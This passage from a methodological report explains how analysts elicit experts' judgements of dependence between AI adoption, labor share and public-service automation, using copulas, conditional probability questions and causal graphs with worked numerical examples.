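Past data can still inform an expert's forecast, but she has to decide which kind of past co-movement resembles her uncertainty. There is little past data on AI adoption, since the current Census series began only in November 2025. The distinction also limits which questions she can be asked. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* points out that questions about how often two things occur together need a population to draw cases from. Countries or firms can serve as that population, but the United States at the end of 2030 is a single case, unless the expert imagines a set of possible futures.

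### Learning that adoption is high and making it high

Suppose AI will be either strong or weak by 2030, with even odds. If it is strong, there is an 80% chance that adoption will exceed 40% and a 70% chance that labor share will end below 57%. If it is weak, these chances are 20% and 30%. Suppose also that, for a given strength of AI, adoption has no effect on labor share. Each indicator is then equally likely to end above or below the economist's median, as in her own forecast.

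If she learns that adoption was high, her probability that AI is strong should be 80%. The chance of a low labor share is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%. But if a government had pushed adoption above 40% with subsidies, she would learn nothing about the strength of AI from high adoption, so the chance of a low labor share would stay at 50%.

The 62% is the right number for forecasting a joint scenario, which is about which values will occur together, for whatever reason. A government deciding whether to subsidize or restrict adoption needs the 50%, which reflects what its own action would change. A joint forecast of the two indicators can't supply the 50%, because the forecast could be the same if adoption were the only cause of the change in labor share. In that case, a subsidy would raise the chance of that change to 62%.

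Firm surveys have the same problem on a smaller scale. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI. A firm's use of AI is therefore evidence that it is productive, but giving AI to an unproductive firm may not make it as productive as the firms that chose to use it.

A question's wording should make clear whether the expert is to treat the condition as new evidence or as the result of a policy. "Suppose the Census Bureau reports that 60% of businesses used AI in late 2030" presents the figure as evidence. "Suppose adoption rises to 60%" is ambiguous, because one expert could read it as evidence and another could imagine a policy that raises adoption.

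Experts' beliefs about what causes what may also affect their probabilities. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* describes a study in which Tversky and Kahneman asked which is more likely, that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The probabilities are equal, and 75 participants said so, but 69 thought the first was more likely and 21 the second. According to the chapter, confusing wording may explain part of the result. An economist who believes that adoption lowers labor share could similarly report a stronger link when the question starts from adoption than when it starts from labor share, although a coherent joint distribution has only one dependence between them.

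### How the three indicators could be linked

The simplest link between two indicators is a common driver, such as better and cheaper AI. This link may be weaker than it looks between AI adoption by firms and public-service automation, because firms face competition, while agencies must follow procurement rules and laws about who may decide a case.

Adoption could also lower labor share directly, if firms spend money on software and computers instead of wages and the income goes to the owners of capital. Automation in government has a similar effect, partly because of how national income is counted, since officials' pay is part of labor income. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 57, including 10 in public salaries. If agencies replace officials who earned 2 with software that costs 2, and all of that payment becomes profit, labor share falls to 55% until the former officials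 find other work. If the agencies save the money instead, national income also falls by 2, because statisticians value most government output at what it costs to produce, and labor share is 55/98, or 56.1%.

This link depends on how labor share is defined. The measure for the nonfarm business sector excludes government salaries, so the payroll cut would not appear in it. Adoption and public-service automation overlap less, since the Census survey covers businesses, though a contractor that processes benefit claims for a state could affect both. An analyst should find these overlaps before questioning experts. Otherwise some experts will include the overlap in their answers and others will describe only the economic effects.

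The remaining possibility is feedback, which matters most to the claim that losses in one domain worsen losses in another. A fall in labor income would reduce payroll taxes, which might push a government to save money by automating. The fall might equally lead voters to block automation, as Jedlička's objection suggests. A question about feedback needs a date for each event, for instance whether a low labor share in 2028 would change the forecast for automation in 2030.

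### From adoption to labor share in an economic model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, traces one of these links in detail. It models the economy as many tasks, each done many times, and AI can either help a worker do a task or do it outright. In the middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of tasks (m) and is used 40% of the time on those tasks (d), so it is involved in 12% of all work. It lowers the cost of that work by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale (a), or about 36%. It replaces the worker in 75% of its uses (ψ), and one new human task appears for every four that AI takes over (ρ = 0.25).

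Their approximate formula for the change in the logarithm of labor share is

−(1 − ρ)ψmd + (1 − σ)ψmda − (1 − σ)(2/3)Δ ln r.

The first term is the loss from automation. When software takes over a task, all the wages for that task go to capital, however small the cost saving. Here the loss is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.0675.

The middle term adds 0.0203 of that back. Korinek and colleagues set σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between tasks as prices change, to 0.5. When σ is below 1, buyers still need the work that people do as it becomes more expensive relative to automated work, so they spend a larger share of their money on it.

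The last term reflects the price of capital, r. Automation requires more computers and buildings, and if suppliers cannot provide them quickly, the rental price of capital rises and its owners receive more. The 2/3 is capital's starting share of income divided by labor's. With a rental price about 4.6% higher, this term subtracts 0.015.

Together these changes lower the logarithm of labor share by about 0.062, which reduces labor share from 60% to 56.4%. The exact solution gives 56.1%. Labor share falls to 59.4% in the mildest scenario and to 45.2% in the most extreme one.

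These three scenarios don't establish how labor share depends on adoption. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them, and in the scenarios where people use AI more, they also assume that it replaces workers more often and creates fewer new tasks. Adoption and these effects could easily vary separately. The table below keeps AI's involvement at 12% of all work and the cost saving at 0.45, and changes only the other assumptions. The 56.1% is the paper's own result. The other values come from its closed-form solution, which leaves out unemployment.

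| Uses of AI that replace the worker | New human tasks per automated task | Labor share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 58.4% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 56.1% |
| 90% | 0 | 53.3% |
| 75% | 1 | 61.1% |

The same amount of AI use is therefore compatible with labor shares eight points apart. Labor share rises in the last case, where a new human task appears for every automated one. That case is plausible, since Korinek and colleagues report estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, and were about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017. An economist who is unsure which period the next few years will resemble should expect a weaker link between AI adoption and labor share than one who is sure.

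The Census measure of adoption weakens the link further because it records only whether a firm uses AI, not how much. Korinek and colleagues start from a survey in which 18% of firms used AI, but set the share of affected work done with AI at 10%, since adopters use it for few tasks and only some of the time. The labor share could be higher if nearly every firm used AI a little than if half of firms used it for almost everything.

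The model also covers only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, and assumes no rapid progress in robotics. It groups workers by occupation, so it doesn't measure public-service automation separately. The supply of capital is uncertain too. Labor share in the middle scenario falls to 55.1% if the supply of capital responds less to a higher return than the paper assumes, but only to 57.0% if capital is available without limit at the old price. Korinek and colleagues leave out politics and the possibility that lost wages reduce spending and so eliminate more jobs, which are the kinds of feedback that interest proponents of the gradual disempowerment thesis.

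### The case for a weak or positive link

So far, AI adoption has risen with little visible change in work. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Korinek and colleagues also describe the labor market effects to date as muted, and point out that this is consistent both with AI's effects remaining small and with a much larger change just beginning.

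The executives do expect AI to raise output at their firms by an average of 0.8% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Neither forecast implies a fall in labor share, which is the average wage times the number of workers, divided by output. If output rises 0.8% and employment falls 0.7%, a wage increase of about 1.5% keeps labor share constant. Effects at single firms also cannot simply be added up, because workers who leave one firm may find jobs at another.

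In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) groups the disagreement about jobs into three camps. One camp, "the patient," expects slow effects because AI cannot yet do many complex tasks, makes errors that people have to check, and requires firms to reorganize their work. If they are right, adoption could rise a lot while labor share hardly changes. The first reason is probably the weakest, since Tawil cites a test in which expert judges rated an AI model's work as good as or better than professionals' in 83% of cases. Firms could still need to check AI's work and reorganize their own even with very capable models.

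"The excited" expect AI to create more work than it removes. They argue that cheaper production makes people richer, so they spend more on services they prefer humans to provide. Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. "The alarmed" reply that this time AI may also learn to do the new jobs, which would leave close to zero new human tasks per automated task. The two groups therefore disagree largely about that number, which is in the table above.

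A positive link could also come from the kind of work AI takes over. Korinek and colleagues cite Autor and Thompson, who find that automating the less skilled tasks in an occupation raises the expertise and pay of the job that remains, while automating the skilled tasks lowers both. But higher pay doesn't guarantee a higher labor share. In the middle scenario, the average wage ends up 2.1% higher than it would have been without AI, but GDP ends up 8.3% higher, so labor share falls. An expert who reports a positive link because she expects wages to rise may be answering a question about wages instead of labor share.

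### Drawing the links before asking for numbers

A set of n indicators has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three indicators have three pairs and ten have 45. Few experts could answer 45 questions about dependence carefully in one session.

A graph of the links can reduce the number of judgments experts have to make. Each indicator is a point, and an arrow between two points means that one influences the other. Experts save work by leaving out arrows between indicators that don't directly influence each other. For example, if they believe that ten indicators are related only because all of them depend on how capable AI becomes, they need to judge ten links, from AI capability to each indicator, instead of 45 pairs. If every indicator is a yes-or-no event, such as passing a threshold, a full joint distribution requires 1,023 probabilities. With AI capability as a common driver that is either strong or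 weak, 21 are enough, one for the chance that capability is strong and two for each indicator (its probability if capability is strong and its probability if capability is weak).

Asking fewer questions relies on conditional independence, meaning that once an expert knows how capable AI has become, learning about one indicator would not change her forecast for another. An analyst can check this by asking, "If you already knew how capable AI was in 2030, would high adoption among firms still change your forecast for public-service automation?" An expert who says yes is thinking of another factor, perhaps a recession or a law that restricts AI everywhere. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* recommends treating a yes as a sign that the graph lacks a variable.

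With only three indicators, a graph saves little or no work. A reasonable graph has five links, with arrows from AI capability to adoption, public-service automation and labor share, and from adoption and public-service automation to labor share. Without the graph, experts would judge only three pairs. The direct link from capability to labor share is necessary because the Census measure of adoption misses how intensively firms use AI. Questions about the links may still be easier, since each concerns a mechanism that experts can discuss. But labor share depends on three variables in this graph, and experts find it hard to judge a probability that depends on several conditions at once.

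Leaving out arrows can also settle the debate in advance. If an analyst draws AI capability as a common driver with no links between the indicators, the forecast cannot show the domains reinforcing one another. Kulveit and colleagues claim that they do and Jedlička disputes it, so the experts should decide whether to draw those arrows. A Bayesian network, a common tool for calculating with such graphs, does not allow arrows to form a loop, so experts who expect labor share and public-service automation to influence each other have to draw each of them at two or more dates, with arrows running only forward in time. Three indicators at two dates make six quantities and fifteen pairs, which is one reason to include feedback only where experts think it matters.

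Experts often know more than they can recall on demand, and discussing the graph before they give numbers helps them remember it. The discussion can also expose links that seem plausible but lack evidence. In a study by Chapman and Chapman, which the same chapter describes, clinicians reported relationships between patients' symptoms and personality traits that did not exist. Asking an expert to explain each arrow, and to describe a future in which it would not hold, gives her a chance to notice links she has no evidence for.

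An expert's explanation should include the background she takes for granted. In an example from Einhorn and Hogarth, a hammer strikes a watch and the glass breaks. Most people blame the hammer, but when the same blow is part of testing in a watch factory, they more often blame a defect in the glass. Similarly, an expert who assumes the law will keep requiring an official to sign benefit decisions may see no link between AI capability and public-service automation, while a colleague who expects that law to change may see a strong one.

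In a group discussion, one confident expert can dictate the graph, or everyone can agree too quickly. When that is a concern, Walls and Quigley, whose advice the chapter repeats, suggest drawing a separate graph with each expert. The analyst can then see which arrows every expert drew and which only one or two did, and ask those one or two to justify their arrows before anyone attaches numbers to them.

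## Asking experts for one indicator given the value of another

Once experts have agreed which links to consider, the analyst still needs numbers for them. A common approach is to tell an expert how one indicator turned out and ask what she now expects of another. The size of the change in her forecast shows how closely she thinks the two are related. The condition can be an exact value or a range, and the expert can answer with quantiles, a rank or a probability. (Some AI surveys use a verbal description of AI progress as the condition instead.)

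### Conditional quantile questions

The analyst starts with the marginal distributions. The economist's 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles are 25%, 40% and 65% for adoption and 52%, 57% and 61% for labor share. The analyst then picks a value of adoption that would tell her something, such as her own 0.9 quantile, which is 60%, and asks:

"Suppose the Census Bureau reports that 60% of businesses used AI in the last survey period of 2030, and you learn nothing else. What would your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for labor share in 2030 be?"

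If she considered the two indicators independent, she would repeat 52%, 57% and 61%. Suppose she instead answers 51%, 55% and 59% (invented, like her other figures). Her median has fallen by two points, and her range has narrowed from nine points to eight.

An analyst can convert her conditional median into a correlation by assuming a normal copula and comparing normal scores. On a smooth curve through her marginal quantiles, an adoption rate of 60% has a score of 1.28 and a labor share of 55% has a score of −0.66. In a normal copula, the score of the conditional median equals the correlation times the score of the conditioning value, so the correlation is −0.66/1.28, or about −0.5. The analyst can then check this correlation against her other two answers. It implies conditional quantiles of 50.7%, 55.1% and 58.9%, which match hers to the nearest percentage point.

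Another conversion, which Werner and colleagues describe and Revie and colleagues tested in 2010, doesn't need a copula. It estimates a mean as 0.63 times the median plus 0.185 times the sum of the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. The economist's mean labor share is then 56.8% before she learns the adoption figure and 55.0% afterwards. The adoption figure is 18.1 points above her mean of 41.9%, and learning it lowers her expected labor share by 1.8 points, or about 0.1 points per point of adoption. To get a Pearson correlation, the analyst multiplies this slope by the ratio of her spread for adoption to her spread for labor share, roughly 40 points to 9, which gives −0.44. This assumes the slope is the same at every level of adoption.

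A variant uses only how much her range narrows. If learning one quantity shrinks her range for another from 9 points to 8, the size of the correlation is √(1 − (8/9)²), or 0.46. This agrees well with the other estimate, but it doesn't show whether the correlation is positive or negative, and it is sensitive to small changes in her answer. A range of 8.5 points would have given 0.33. A range wider than 9 points, which is a reasonable response to surprising news, would have left the formula with no solution.

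One conditioning value is not enough to tell whether the relationship is nonlinear, so the analyst repeats the question with adoption at 28% and 40%, the economist's 0.1 and 0.5 quantiles. The table compares the economist's median answers with those of a colleague who has the same marginals.

| Adoption turns out to be | Economist's median labor share | Colleague's median labor share |
|---|---|---|
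| 28% | 58.5% | 56% |
| 40% | 57% | 58.5% |
| 60% | 55% | 55% |

The economist expects labor share to fall steadily as adoption rises. Her colleague expects it to be highest at moderate adoption, much as wages first rise and then collapse in the simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues. They give the same answer for 60% adoption, so an analyst who asked only about that level would assign both a correlation of about −0.5. Using only the colleague's answer for 28% adoption would give about +0.26.

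The answers must also agree with the marginals. If the colleague's conditional medians were below 57% at every level of adoption, she would be giving labor share more than a 50% chance of ending below 57%, which contradicts her own median. Because she expects low labor shares at both ends of the adoption range, to be consistent she must expect a higher one in the middle.

### Expected conditional quantiles

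The analyst can also ask the expert to answer with a quantile of their own distribution: "Suppose adoption turns out to be 60%, your 0.9 quantile. At what quantile of your distribution for labor share would you expect it to fall, on average?" An answer of 0.5 means independence. With adoption at its 0.9 quantile, the answer can range from 0.1, for perfect negative dependence, to 0.9, for perfect positive dependence.

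Werner and colleagues give the conversion to Spearman's rho. If q is the quantile of the condition,

r = (answer − 0.5) / (q − 0.5).

An answer of 0.30 at q = 0.9 gives r = −0.2/0.4 = −0.5. On the economist's curve, the 0.30 quantile of labor share is about 55.4%.

The formula assumes that the expected rank of labor share changes linearly with the rank of adoption. Under a normal copula the relationship is curved, slightly in the middle and more at the ends. When Spearman's rho is −0.48 and adoption reaches its 0.99 quantile, the expected rank of labor share is 0.26 under the linear assumption but 0.19 under a normal copula. When the condition is near the median, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies errors in the expert's answer. An error of 0.05 changes r by 0.125 when q is 0.9, but by 0.5 when q is 0.6.

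Asking at several values of q helps with both problems. Morales, Kurowicka and Roelen report in *Eliciting Conditional and Unconditional Rank Correlations from Conditional Probabilities* that Clemen and Reilly suggested collecting several such answers from each expert and fitting the line by least squares. The analyst should look at the separate answers before fitting the line. If an expert answers 0.30 at q = 0.9 and 0.45 at q = 0.1, the two estimates are −0.5 and +0.125, and the fitted value of −0.19 is close to neither.

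Experts asked for the average rank of labor share can easily report the rank of the most typical labor share instead. In a normal copula with a correlation of −0.5, the median labor share has a rank of 0.26 when adoption is at its 0.9 quantile, but the average rank is 0.31. The formula converts these ranks to Spearman's rho estimates of −0.60 and −0.47, and the correct value is −0.48. Asking for labor share in percent, as in the conditional quantile question, avoids this problem and leaves the conversion to the analyst.

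### Conditional exceedance probabilities

A conditional exceedance probability is the chance that one quantity is above a stated quantile, given that another is above its own. The examples here again use the non-labor share of income, so a labor share below 57% becomes a non-labor share above 43%. The analyst asks, "Suppose adoption turns out to be above your median of 40%. What is the probability that the non-labor share will be above your median of 43%?"

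If the two indicators were independent, the answer would be 50%. If the economist instead answers 2/3, the probability that both indicators are above their medians is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, because adoption is above its median with probability 1/2. In a normal copula with correlation r, this joint probability equals 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Setting it to 1/3 gives arcsin(r) = π/6, so r = 0.5. For any answer P at the medians, r = sin(π(P − 1/2)), so an answer of 75% gives a correlation of 0.71 and an answer of 90% gives 0.95.

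Other thresholds are possible, but the conversion then depends more on the choice of copula. Morales and colleagues compared the normal copula with the minimum-information copula, which is as close to independence as a given correlation allows. The two gave similar curves at the medians and clearly different ones at the 0.7 quantiles. The joint European and American nuclear studies also used medians.

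An analyst can add a third indicator by extending the condition: "Suppose adoption is above 40% and the non-labor share is above 43%. What is the probability that public-service automation will be above 15%, your median?" The economist's earlier answers limit what she can consistently say here. Suppose she has said that, given high adoption alone, the chance of high public-service automation is also 2/3. Of 300 equally likely futures, 150 have high adoption, and of those, 100 have a high non-labor share and 100 have high automation. At most 50 of the high-automation futures can fall outside the 100 with a high non-labor share, so at least 50 must fall within them. Her answer therefore has to be between 50% and 100%. A normal copula with all three correlations at 0.5 would give 75%.

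Morales and colleagues work through a longer chain of mutually independent conditions. If the expert answers 75% with one condition, the answer with two must be at least about 50%. If the second answer is 65%, a normal copula limits the answer with three conditions to between 36.5% and 94.5%. Each answer limits the next because a new condition can explain only the dependence that the earlier ones left unexplained.

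They tried the method on one expert, an airline pilot and researcher, in a two-and-a-half-hour session in December 2005. The target was the number of missed approaches, in which a crew abandons a landing and goes around, per 100,000 flights at Schiphol airport. The pilot judged the chance that this number would be high on flights where a growing list of other quantities were above their medians.

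| Condition added (above its median) | Pilot's answer | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the aircraft ahead | 15% | any |
| Cross wind | 18% | 0–30% |
| Deviation from target speed | 20% | 1–35% |
| Crew sleepiness | 24% | 2–38% |
| Visibility | 22% | 4–45% |
| Remaining fuel | 24% | 3–40% |

The analysts computed each range during the session but report showing it to the pilot only after he had answered, which avoids drawing his answer towards the middle of the range. They found that the ranges helped him understand what dependence meant and made him more willing to accept the method. They asked seven questions, including one about the marginal distribution, whereas a conditional probability table for the same model, with each quantity divided into intervals, would have needed over 1.2 million entries.

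The questions also became harder to make sense of as more conditions were added. The pilot had to compare 50,000 selected flights with 50,000 random ones. But if separation and cross wind are independent, only about 25,000 of the 100,000 flights have both above their medians, so the comparison no longer works as worded. With all six conditions, about one flight in 64 qualifies. Werner and colleagues report that experts in earlier studies became more concerned as the list of conditions grew. With ten AI indicators, a chain of conditions would soon describe futures too specific for anyone to have a considered view of them.

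### "Equal to" and "above"

The same beliefs imply different answers when an expert is asked to suppose that adoption is 60% and when asked to suppose that it is above 60%. With a normal copula and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the non-labor share exceeds 47%, its 0.9 quantile, is 23% if adoption is exactly 60% and 32% if it is above 60%. The second chance is higher because it also covers futures in which adoption reaches 70% or more.

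The difference between asking about "above 40%" and "exactly 40%" is greatest at the median. If adoption is exactly 40%, the chance that the non-labor share ends above 43% is 50% whatever the correlation, because adoption is at the economist's median. An expert who reads "above 40%" as "about 40%" will therefore answer 50%, and the analyst will record independence even if the expert thinks the two are closely linked. Werner and colleagues note that O'Hagan and colleagues consider "equal to" the easier condition to think about. It suits conditional quantile questions, where the analyst can choose a value well away from the median.

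Wording conditions as "above" a value also causes problems when there is more than one condition. Suppose the economist believes that public-service automation depends only on adoption. Learning that the non-labor share is also high should still raise her probability of high automation slightly, because it suggests that adoption is well above 40%. In the normal copula with correlations of 0.5, the probability rises from 66.7% to 68.5%. An analyst could mistake this rise for a direct link between the non-labor share and automation. Giving exact values for the conditions removes the effect.

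### Common errors in conditional judgements

Werner's doctoral thesis, *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty* (2018), reports that most of the documented errors in judging dependence concern conditional judgements. Part of the reason may be that schools teach probability with coin tosses and other games with equally likely outcomes, which give students little practice in revising a belief after learning something new.

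Confusing the inverse means giving the probability of A given B when asked for the probability of B given A. With a correlation of 0.5 in a normal copula, 1,000 equally likely futures would include 100 with a non-labor share above 47%, 500 with adoption above 40%, and 84 with both. The chance of high adoption given the high non-labor share is therefore 84%, while the chance of the high non-labor share given high adoption is 17%. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* recommends asking for frequencies, such as "in how many of these 500 futures?", and drawing a diagram. The analyst can also set both thresholds at the same quantile. The two groups of futures are then the same size, so the two conditional probabilities are equal and swapping them does no harm.

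Another error is to give the joint probability instead of the conditional one. Suppose the economist thinks there is a 1/3 probability that both indicators will end above their medians. If she gives 1/3 as her conditional answer, the conversion formula yields a correlation of −0.5 instead of +0.5. An analyst can catch this by putting her answer into words and asking her, "So high adoption makes a high non-labor share less likely?"

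Quantile formats are affected most when experts neglect regression to the mean. Kahneman and Tversky described in 1973 how people translate a position on one scale directly into an equally extreme position on another, without allowing for an imperfect relationship. An expert who does this and is told that adoption is at its 0.9 quantile puts labor share at its 0.1 quantile, 53%, which implies that adoption determines labor share completely. To avoid this, experts can start from the usual value and its spread and move only part of the way. The economist would start from 57% and judge how much of the four-point gap to 53% the adoption figure justifies. Her answer of 55% covers half of it.

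People also sometimes change their minds less than Bayes' theorem implies, which makes dependence look too weak. The analyst can then ask separately how likely the evidence would be under each outcome. If high adoption has a probability of 2/3 in futures with a high non-labor share and 1/3 in the others, observing it doubles the odds of a high non-labor share, so an economist who started at even odds should end at a probability of 2/3. An expert who is reluctant to move that far may still accept the two likelihoods that imply it.

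Illusory correlation, the belief in a link for which there is no evidence, is a particular danger with conditional questions because the condition prompts people to imagine a causal explanation. A person asked to suppose that adoption is 60% will probably think first of the mechanism that makes the question interesting. The usual remedies are past statistics and counterexamples. For AI adoption, elicitors have to rely mostly on counterexamples, such as a future in which adoption reaches 60% and labor share rises.

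### Sequential refined partitioning

A rare joint scenario depends on the indicators' extreme values, and asking experts about medians reveals little about those. *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (Werner, Bedford and Quigley, 2018) proposes a way to ask about extremes without long lists of conditions. It aims to avoid asking so many questions that the experts' answers may fit no joint distribution, or so few that many joint distributions remain possible.

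Their procedure starts with the exceedance question at the medians, then divides the possible futures into smaller and smaller rectangles. Every question has a single condition. Suppose the economist has answered 2/3 at the medians, so that both adoption and the non-labor share are above their medians in 100 of 300 futures. The analyst next asks for the chance that the non-labor share is above 43% if adoption is above 60%. Adoption is above 60% in 30 futures, and she answers 80%, or 24 of them. The analyst then reverses the condition and asks for the chance that adoption is above 40% if the non-labor share is above 47%, and she again answers 80%.

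The last question is about the corner where both indicators are highest: "Suppose adoption is above 60%. What is the probability that the non-labor share is above 47%?" Before she answers, the analyst calculates which answers are still possible. In general this takes a linear program with at most twelve unknowns and nine constraints, however many questions she has already answered. Here counting is enough. Only 24 of the 30 futures with adoption above 60% have a non-labor share above 43%, so at most 24 can have one above 47%. The analyst tells her that her answer must be between 0% and 80%, and that independence would imply 10%. If she says 30%, her four answers and her marginals determine the probabilities of all nine rectangles.

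| Futures out of 300 | Non-labor share up to 43% | 43% to 47% | Above 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption up to 40% | 100 | 44 | 6 |
| Adoption 40% to 60% | 44 | 61 | 15 |
| Adoption above 60% | 6 | 15 | 9 |

Within each rectangle the method spreads the probability evenly over the ranks, since the expert has said nothing more. This gives the distribution closest to independence that agrees with her answers. The analyst can therefore stop after any question with a single complete joint distribution, or go on to ask about the 0.99 quantiles.

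Werner, Bedford and Quigley applied the procedure to the number of terrorist attacks in Central Asia and Western Europe in 2017, which is of interest to insurers. Sixteen experts supplied the marginals. Anyone giving dependence judgements, whether one of the sixteen or another professional who accepted their combined results, would have to use the same marginals, because experts who start from different medians are answering different questions. A single specialist in modelling terrorism risk then gave these judgements. The specialist judged that if Central Asia had more attacks than its median of 73, the chance of Western Europe exceeding its median of 62 would be 50%, which implies independence.

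The other answers are harder to interpret. If Central Asia had more than 199 attacks, its 0.95 quantile, the expert put the chance of more than 62 in Western Europe, the median there, at only 3%. The paper describes the expert's view as slightly negative dependence, close to independence, but under independence this answer would have been 50%. The probability that both events happen would have been 2.5%, so the expert may have given a joint probability by mistake. Under the same condition, the printed chance of more than 197 attacks in Western Europe is 2.5%, while the chance of more than 225 is 4%. This is impossible, since any year with more than 225 attacks also has more than 197. It may be a misprint, because exchanging the last two answers in the paper's list would remove most of the conflict. The calculated ranges can prevent contradictions like this one, but they cannot reveal that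 an expert has misunderstood a question if the mistaken answer is possible.

### Conditional scenario mapping

The same expert prepared for the questions with conditional scenario mapping, a method for working out reasons before giving numbers. *Mapping conditional scenarios for knowledge structuring in tail dependence elicitation* (Werner, 2017) divides a scenario into triggering events, enabling conditions and the specified outcome. A trigger can be sudden, such as an oil price shock, or develop slowly. Enabling conditions are the trends that follow from the trigger, such as lower economic growth.

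The expert first works backwards from the condition to its possible causes. For "adoption is above 40%", the economist might find three: AI systems become much more capable, a shortage of workers pushes firms to automate, or a government subsidizes AI. She then works forwards from each cause to labor share. More capable AI would probably lower labor share, a shortage of workers would support wages and might keep labor share up, and a subsidy might have little effect. The method leaves the weighing of the causes to her, but she could do it with numbers. If the causes account for 50%, 30% and 20% of her high-adoption futures, and the chance of a labor share below 57% is 90%, 40% and 50% under each, the conditional probability is 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.10, or 67%.

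Working backwards first makes it harder for the expert to answer from the one mechanism that comes to mind, and counterexamples like the shortage route guard against illusory correlation. Working backwards also helps her treat the condition as evidence, because she has to consider why adoption might be high instead of imagining that someone raised it. A map can still be one-sided if she thinks only of triggers that support her view, so *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* suggests recruiting experts with different backgrounds.

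Werner's case concerns a master's degree in Business Analysis and Consulting at a British university and one in Data Science that was due to start there the following year. Five experts mapped scenarios for the two courses' tuition income in 2020/21, four years ahead, and then answered two questions. If the business course earned less than its median of £929,000, what was the chance that the data science course would earn less than its median of £923,000? And if the business course earned less than its 0.05 quantile of £417,000, what was the chance that the data science course would earn less than its 0.05 quantile of £402,000?

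| | Both below their medians | Both below their 0.05 quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Expert 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Expert 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expert 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Expert 5 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.76 |

If the two incomes were independent, the answers would be 0.50 and 0.05, so all five experts saw a strong link, particularly in a very bad year. The average answer at the medians corresponds to a correlation of 0.79 in a normal copula, which would put the chance in the second column at about 0.48. The experts' average of 0.76 is much higher, so most of them thought that a collapse in the income of one course would very probably come with a collapse in the other. Expert 5, the exception, gave the highest answer at the medians and the lowest at the extremes. Asking only about the medians would have ranked the experts in nearly the reverse order of their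 views about a very bad year.

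## Asking experts how strongly two indicators are related

In a conditional question, an expert forecasts one indicator given a particular value of another. An analyst can also ask how strongly the two are related overall. This may take only one question for each pair of indicators, but the expert has to express her beliefs as a measure of strength, and she and the analyst must have the same measure in mind.

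### Direct rank correlation

The shortest option is to ask for the correlation directly: "Think of all the ways the US economy could turn out at the end of 2030. On a scale from −1 to 1, what is Spearman's rank correlation between the share of businesses using AI and labor share?" The economist's earlier answers implied a correlation of −0.5 in a normal copula, so a consistent answer would be −0.48.

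The question has to name the measure of dependence. If an expert answers −0.5 and means Spearman's rho, the correlation r in a normal copula is 2 sin(πρ/6), or −0.52. If she means Kendall's tau, r is sin(πτ/2), or −0.71. Suppose adoption has a 10% chance of ending above 60%, and labor share has a 10% chance of ending below 53%. The chance that both happen is a little over 3% if she means rho and nearly 5% if she means tau.

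She also has to know that, in a normal copula, a correlation of −0.5 means that labor share ends below its median in two thirds of the futures with above-median adoption. Measured in normal scores, learning the adoption figure would remove 25% of the variance of labor share, not half, and narrow her range by only 13%. An economist who thinks that adoption explains half the variance should answer −0.71. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) suggests asking experts who know regression for the percentage of variance explained. The analyst then takes the square root and asks separately whether the relationship is positive or negative.

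Analysts usually prefer rank correlation to Pearson (product-moment) correlation because the meaning of a rank correlation does not depend on the marginal distributions. Suppose an expert's distribution for adoption is normal and her distribution for spending on AI is lognormal, with a long upper tail and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. Even if she thinks adoption completely determines spending and the two always rise together, the Pearson correlation cannot exceed 0.76. She would have to work out that limit to give the correct Pearson correlation, whereas the rank correlation is 1.

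Neither kind can describe a relationship that changes direction, such as the one the economist's colleague expects, in which labor share is highest at moderate adoption. Clemen and Reilly suggest that transforming a variable may solve the problem. The analyst could ask her about the correlation between labor share and the distance of adoption from 40%, although a model would then also need to include whether adoption is above or below 40%.

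Experts who dislike numbers can choose from a set of scatter plots, each showing a different correlation. It is unclear how well people do this. Clemen and Reilly cite a 1982 study by Gokhale and Press as evidence that people with statistical training can judge the correlation in a plot reasonably accurately, while Werner and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that even trained statisticians have difficulty. Choosing the plot that matches one's own beliefs is probably harder than judging a plot of someone else's data.

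A more basic objection is that nobody can observe a correlation. The United States will have one adoption rate and one labor share at the end of 2030, and these cannot show whether a correlation of −0.48 was right. Nonetheless, *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) found direct estimation more accurate than the other methods it tested.

### A seven-point verbal scale

An expert can also describe the relationship in words: "How are AI adoption and labor share related across the possible futures for 2030: strongly negative, negative, slightly negative, unrelated, slightly positive, positive or strongly positive?" The analyst numbers the answers from S = 1 to S = 7 and converts them to Spearman's rho with

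ρ = (S − 4)/3.

The seven answers become −1, −0.67, −0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. An economist who believes the value is −0.48 has to choose between "negative" and "slightly negative". Her choice implies either a 4.5% or a 2.4% chance of adoption above 60% with a labor share below 53%, while her belief implies 3.2%. The end points are worse, because "strongly negative" becomes perfect dependence, which few people mean by those words. An analyst could allow answers between the points, or assign the end points values such as ±0.9.

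Words can also stand for conditional probabilities. The scale that Swain and Guttmann introduced in 1983 for operator errors has five levels, each with a number K: 0 for complete dependence, 1 for high, 6 for medium, 19 for low and infinity for none. If B is the second error and A the first, then

P(B given A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1).

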